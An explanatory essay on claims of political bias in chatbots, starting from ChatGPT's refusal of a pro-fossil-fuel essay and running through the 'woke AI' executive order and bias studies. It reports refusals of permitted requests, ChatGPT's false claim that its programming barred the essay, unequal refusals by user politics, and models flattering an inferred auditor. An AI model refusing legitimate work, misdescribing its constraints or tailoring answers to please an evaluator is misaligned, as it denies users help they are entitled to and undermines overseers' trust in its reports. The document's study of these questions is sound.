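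Flux's *Right wing figures are reusing their bogus complaints about the media* (2023) questioned the complainers' motives, comparing them to sports fans who shout at a referee to win the next decision. Some may well have hoped for that, but their motives don't change what ChatGPT wrote, and OpenAI conceded that many of the concerns users raised were valid.

### Whether "lie" was the right word

Musk had linked political bias with lying before he saw Epstein's post. On 16 December, after Altman complained about users coaxing offensive answers out of ChatGPT, Musk wrote that training AI "to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly" (Prakash, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’*). He repeated the idea a week later in his response to Epstein.

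The fossil-fuel refusal is better described as one-sided than as a lie. A lie is normally a statement the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive, and most of the refusal doesn't qualify because the harms it listed are real. The closest thing to a falsehood was ChatGPT's claim that its programming prevented it from writing the essay, since it wrote one for another user within days. Its claim that it could not admire any political figure was false in the same way. But Gaumond and Wittes point out that ChatGPT was not trying to deceive anyone, and there is no evidence that OpenAI trained it to give reasons the company knew to be untrue.

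### New chatbots and a government order

Epstein later released his own chatbot. His *Introducing: AlexAI* describes a tool that answers questions about energy and climate "based on my thinking and work", and gives no sign that the 2022 refusal prompted him to build it. He charged for full access at first and then made it free. At that point the chatbot was running on GPT-4, according to his *Ask AlexAI Anything*. GPT-4 is an OpenAI model, so the company's technology could routinely produce arguments for his position when given the right instructions and material.

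Musk's rival to ChatGPT also had several causes. He had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and objected to its profit-making arm and its ties to Microsoft as well as its politics. By February 2023 he was reportedly planning a competitor. According to Hetzner (2023), in *‘Based AI’*, he praised Microsoft's Bing chatbot that month as "based", internet slang for unapologetically frank, after it compared a reporter to Hitler. His company xAI launched the chatbot Grok later that year.

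A later version of Grok went well beyond what Epstein had asked of ChatGPT. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that, when asked about the threat from climate change, Grok promoted fringe views that earlier versions had not. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini gave the mainstream scientific view. Epstein had asked for a one-sided essay, which a reader would know to be advocacy, but someone who asks Grok an ordinary question has no such warning.

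The complaint about "woke AI" became federal policy on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order on the AI models that government agencies buy. Axios (2025) reported him saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires models to be truthful when asked for facts and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". It bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

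The order doesn't mention fossil fuels. Two of its three examples concern images, including one model's changes to the race or sex of historical figures. The third is a model's answer that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, which resembles Sibarium's bomb question with misgendering in place of the slur. The ban on built-in judgements would probably not have covered Epstein's refusal, which seems to have been unintended, though the broader demand for neutrality might have.

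In December 2025 the White House budget office issued a memo telling agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) set a deadline of 11 March 2026 for agencies to update their purchasing rules. Sellers must provide basic documents about their models and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies that want more assurance can request the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. These tests are a more systematic version of what Hochman and others had tried. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

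By late 2026, agencies were applying the order in different ways. On 20 October, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them model contract language they could adapt, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, had softened its terms after companies objected to a draft. Its new contract clause took effect on 19 October, with formal rulemaking still to come, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

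Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the GSA clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors need only make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively, but the government may test the models for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend their use at any time. ChatGPT's unrequested offer to write Fox an essay on renewable energy might fail such a test, while a bare refusal of Epstein's prompt probably would not.

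## What tests of political bias have found

### Why one attempt per side proves little

Suppose a chatbot has no political leaning and refuses 30 per cent of requests for an argument at random, whichever side the argument is for. If someone asks it once for an essay on using more fossil fuels and once for an essay on using more renewable energy, the chance that it refuses only the first request is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 per cent. It is equally likely to refuse only the second, so 42 per cent of people who try this will see a difference that isn't caused by bias. If a hundred people tried it and posted only the cases where the chatbot refused just the fossil-fuel essay, about 21 screenshots of apparent bias would appear on Twitter.

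Repeating the test solves most of the problem. With 50 attempts per side, the standard error of the gap between the two refusal rates, roughly the size of a typical chance difference, is √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 9 percentage points. A 40-point gap would be more than four times that and therefore strong evidence of unequal treatment. A 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. A tester would need about 670 attempts per side to cut the standard error to 2.5 points, which would make even a 5-point gap stand out.

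Running one pair of prompts fifty times still covers only one subject and one wording. Supporting a claim about political bias in general also requires many subjects, and the better tests use hundreds.

Results also depend on what the tester measures. Some researchers ask a model for its opinions, some look for slant in the text it writes, and some record which requests it refuses. These methods can give different results, because a model that gives left-wing answers to a questionnaire may still write a good essay arguing for a right-wing position when a user requests one. Epstein complained that ChatGPT refused to write an essay, so only a comparison of refusals tests his complaint directly.

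### Stated opinions

The first researchers to study ChatGPT's politics mostly used political orientation tests, questionnaires that place the answerer on a political scale. In January 2023 Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte posted *The political ideology of conversational AI*. They had given ChatGPT 630 political statements, most of them from German and Dutch websites that help voters choose a party, and concluded that it had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation". David Rozado, who had published his first results on a blog in December 2022, gave ChatGPT 15 orientation tests, and 14 of them placed it on the left.

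Brookings' *The politics of AI* describes an April 2023 experiment that also checked whether ChatGPT's answers were consistent. The researchers gave it a statement and its opposite in separate chats, told it to consider only facts, and allowed it to reply only "Support" or "Not support". ChatGPT supported a right to abortion, higher taxes on high incomes and a ban on selling semi-automatic weapons, and it rejected the opposite statements. But it answered "Not support" both to the statement that a universal basic income would be good policy and to the statement that it would be bad policy. It did the same with American intervention abroad to promote democracy and with "stand your ground" gun laws. On these three topics, testing only one of the two statements would have made ChatGPT appear to hold a firm opinion.

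Brookings called these answers inconsistent, which may be too harsh, because ChatGPT was asked whether facts support each statement, and they might support neither claim about a basic income. But by that standard, ChatGPT should also have answered "Not support" to the statement that abortion should be a woman's right, since facts alone can't establish what should be a right. It seems to have applied the instruction strictly to some subjects and loosely to others, and when it applied the instruction loosely, its answers often leaned left.

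However, people rarely ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire. For *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues gave ten models the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and no neutral option. Most earlier researchers had added an instruction that forced the model to choose. Without one, three of the four GPT models tested never picked an option. In a sample of these non-answers from all ten models, 63 per cent gave arguments for both sides and only 6 per cent were refusals.

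Forced answers also changed with trivial rewording. A version of GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original ChatGPT, agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers contradicted each other in this way on 23 of the 62 statements. Across ten wordings, its overall position moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. But it stayed in the left-libertarian quarter, so the objection casts more doubt on the exact scores than on the finding that ChatGPT leaned left.

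Later work also casts some doubt on the direction of the bias. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models three sets of survey questions, and all six leaned left. They then added a sentence in which the user identified as a conservative Republican. On the 500 questions that most divide the American parties, the share of answers closer to those of Democrats fell from 70–77 per cent to 14–43 per cent. When the user identified as a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose only to 85–93 per cent.

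Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. With no information about the user, the models chose the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time, and when asked to describe the likely questioner, they nearly always named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. Part of the measured lean may therefore come from models tailoring their answers to please an assumed academic. The paper reports a shift to the right eight times as large as the shift to the left, but this may partly reflect the starting point, because a model that starts well to the left has little room to move further in that direction.

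*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters. Many models looked moderate overall only because their strong positions on different issues cancelled out. A single model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one issue and to the right of committed Republicans on another, so a model's overall score is a poor guide to how it will treat fossil fuels.

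The same researchers ran an experiment in which voters discussed a policy issue with a model. Ordinary conversations had no detectable effect on the voters' views. When the researchers instructed the model to argue for one side, views moved by over 10 percentage points more than in ordinary conversations. If that holds generally, a chatbot's readiness to argue for each side, which was the subject of Epstein's complaint, matters more than the opinions it gives in a questionnaire.

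### Slant in written answers

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues had 7,434 people rate AI models' answers to 200 questions from the forum site Reddit on 20 disputed American issues. The raters didn't know which model had written each answer. On average, default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama models got more approval from the liberal side of an issue, while those from Musk's Grok did not. The lean varied by issue, and on a few issues most of the models leaned conservative.

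Answers that gave each side one short paragraph did much better, with the two sides' approval differing by less than 5 per cent on average. The researchers asked only about questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and not questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. That was sensible, because a vague answer can win equal approval from both sides of a factual dispute.

Developers have built their own tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, one of them energy independence. Each topic has five versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in wording. OpenAI scored the answers for five faults:

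- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user hasn't asked for one side
- amplifying the user's charged language
- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- refusing a political request without a good reason

GPT-5's bias score was about 30 per cent lower than those of OpenAI's earlier models. Refusals were rare. Emotionally charged liberal prompts pulled answers away from neutrality more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias, but it said the figure is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare.

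Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tested for slant by making the same request about two opposed subjects. In one example, GPT-5.5 produced a ten-point case against Christianity but, when asked for one against Islam, said it couldn't help with "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered some narrower criticisms. Across 1,000 such pairs, GPT-5.5 scored 38 per cent for consistency of tone. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest score of any existing model, at 47 per cent.

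Those low scores depend on whether the paired subjects are counterparts. Socialism and capitalism are a reasonable pair. Empathy and logic, which the researchers coded as left and right, are not obviously opposed, and a model that writes differently about the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker and the white nationalist Nick Fuentes may be reflecting real differences between them. GPT-5.5 was both the grader and one of the models tested, though the researchers report that other graders ranked the models in the same order.

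### Refusals and unequal help

*Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (2025), by Motoki and colleagues, is closer to Epstein's complaint because it found that ChatGPT repeatedly refused to produce content representing certain mainstream views, citing concerns about misinformation and bias. ChatGPT had similarly appealed to scientific consensus when it refused to argue for fossil fuels.

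In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a paired-prompt test, which compares a model's answers to the same request made for two opposing positions. It contains 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A model passes on a pair if it helps both sides to a similar degree or declines both. Scores ranged from 66 per cent for Meta's Llama 4 to 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. National Review had made the same kind of comparison by hand in January 2023 with a few prompts.

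Anthropic and OpenAI both tested their own products and used AI models as graders. A grader from the same company may share the blind spots of the model it is grading. Anthropic's test is somewhat more credible because a competitor's model scored highest and because the company released its prompts so that others could repeat the test. Phan and colleagues repeated it in May 2026 with newer models and a different grader.

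| Model | Even-handed | Refusals | Answers that volunteered opposing views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% | 27% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% | 30% |

Refusals explain little of the unevenness in GPT-5.5. If it refused 1 per cent of requests, at most about 2 per cent of the pairs contained a refusal, yet it fell 10 points short of even-handedness. The rest must come from answers that were shorter, weaker or more hedged for one side, which is harder to show in a screenshot than a refusal. Musk has promoted Grok as the alternative to biased chatbots, but Grok 4.3 did by far the worst, though its score doesn't show which side it favoured.

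Telling a model to be balanced can make it less helpful. Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website and ran their 1,000 pairs again. Consistency of tone rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but the helpfulness score fell from 64 to 52 per cent. Boucher had encountered the same trade-off in 2023, when ChatGPT gave him the case for fossil fuels but surrounded it with disclaimers.

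Further training worked better. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on roughly 1,000 prompts, rewarding it for being balanced and helpful. On Anthropic's test, its score rose from 82 to 98 per cent and its refusals fell from 4 per cent to none. The result suggests that developers can now remove most unequal refusals with fairly little training data, at least the kinds they think to measure.

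A model can also answer the same question differently depending on who asks it. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models short biographies of invented users and then asked survey questions. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused to answer 25.5 per cent of the time when the user was conservative, 16.2 per cent when liberal and 11.9 per cent when neutral. Llama 4 Scout refused conservatives more than four times as often as liberals. GPT-6 Luna refused only 2.4 per cent of the time overall, with little difference between users.

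Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, got nearly the opposite result from a larger Claude model. In his simulated conversations about abortion, Claude Opus 4.8 answered strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and almost never answered anyone else. The two studies measured different things. Timoneda's users pressed the model twice for a direct answer, and he counted a reply that took no position as a refusal. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked once for a rating on a five-point scale. Haiku's refusals in their study were heavily concentrated on abortion, where it declined 72 per cent of the time.

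Both studies show that a user's politics can affect whether a model gives its opinion. They don't show that Claude would refuse to write an essay for a conservative, because they didn't test essay requests.

Timoneda's conversations also covered climate change. Five of the six systems gave much the same firm answer about the science whatever the user had said beforehand, while Grok 4.3 conceded more to sceptics. A model can be firm about the science and still write the essay Epstein wanted.

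Unequal refusals don't always follow party lines. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, by the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, looks at refusals to engage in political criticism. It suggests that applications built on many major models may be inadvertently passing on the restrictions of governments that try to stifle such criticism. If so, this is another political pattern in refusals that no developer chose.

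### Contentious arguments and fossil fuels today

SpeechMap, a volunteer project, asks models to write contentious speech and has an AI grader sort the replies. Of 569,000 replies from 269 models, about 64 per cent did what the user asked, 28 per cent were refusals, and most of the rest were evasive. Compliance varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 complied 98 per cent of the time with its reasoning mode on and 63 per cent with it off, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning complied 29 per cent of the time.

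In an earlier ranking of 19 developers, SpeechMap placed OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th. The Future of Free Speech ran more than 500 prompts asking for arguments and social media posts from particular viewpoints. It ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 second and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 third out of eight models, and found that refusals had declined since 2024.

Whether OpenAI's models count as restrictive depends heavily on which requests a tester picks. Scores also depend on the grader. When SpeechMap replaced GPT-4o with a Grok model as its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score dropped from 35 to 29 per cent, although its answers were identical.

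SpeechMap has also shown how quickly a developer can change a model's refusals. After Grok 4 Fast scored unusually low on its test, xAI rewrote the hidden instructions the model receives before each conversation and asked for a retest. Compliance in reasoning mode rose from 78 to 94 per cent without any retraining. Someone who compared screenshots from before and after would have been right to suspect a deliberate change.

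SpeechMap's updates give no separate figure for fossil fuels, and none of Phan and colleagues' 50 pairs of subjects concerns energy. In Anthropic's test, which predates GPT-6, GPT-5.5 refused 1 per cent of requests, the nearest thing to an estimate for a recent OpenAI model. A flat refusal of Epstein's prompt would now be surprising, but an answer might well include caveats, since GPT-5.5 volunteered opposing views in more than a third of its answers.

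With refusals that rare, counting them would no longer be a good way to test his complaint. At a refusal rate of 1 per cent, 50 attempts would produce no refusals about 60 per cent of the time. A tester today would do better to collect 50 essays for each side and have people compare their length, quality and number of caveats without knowing which model wrote them.
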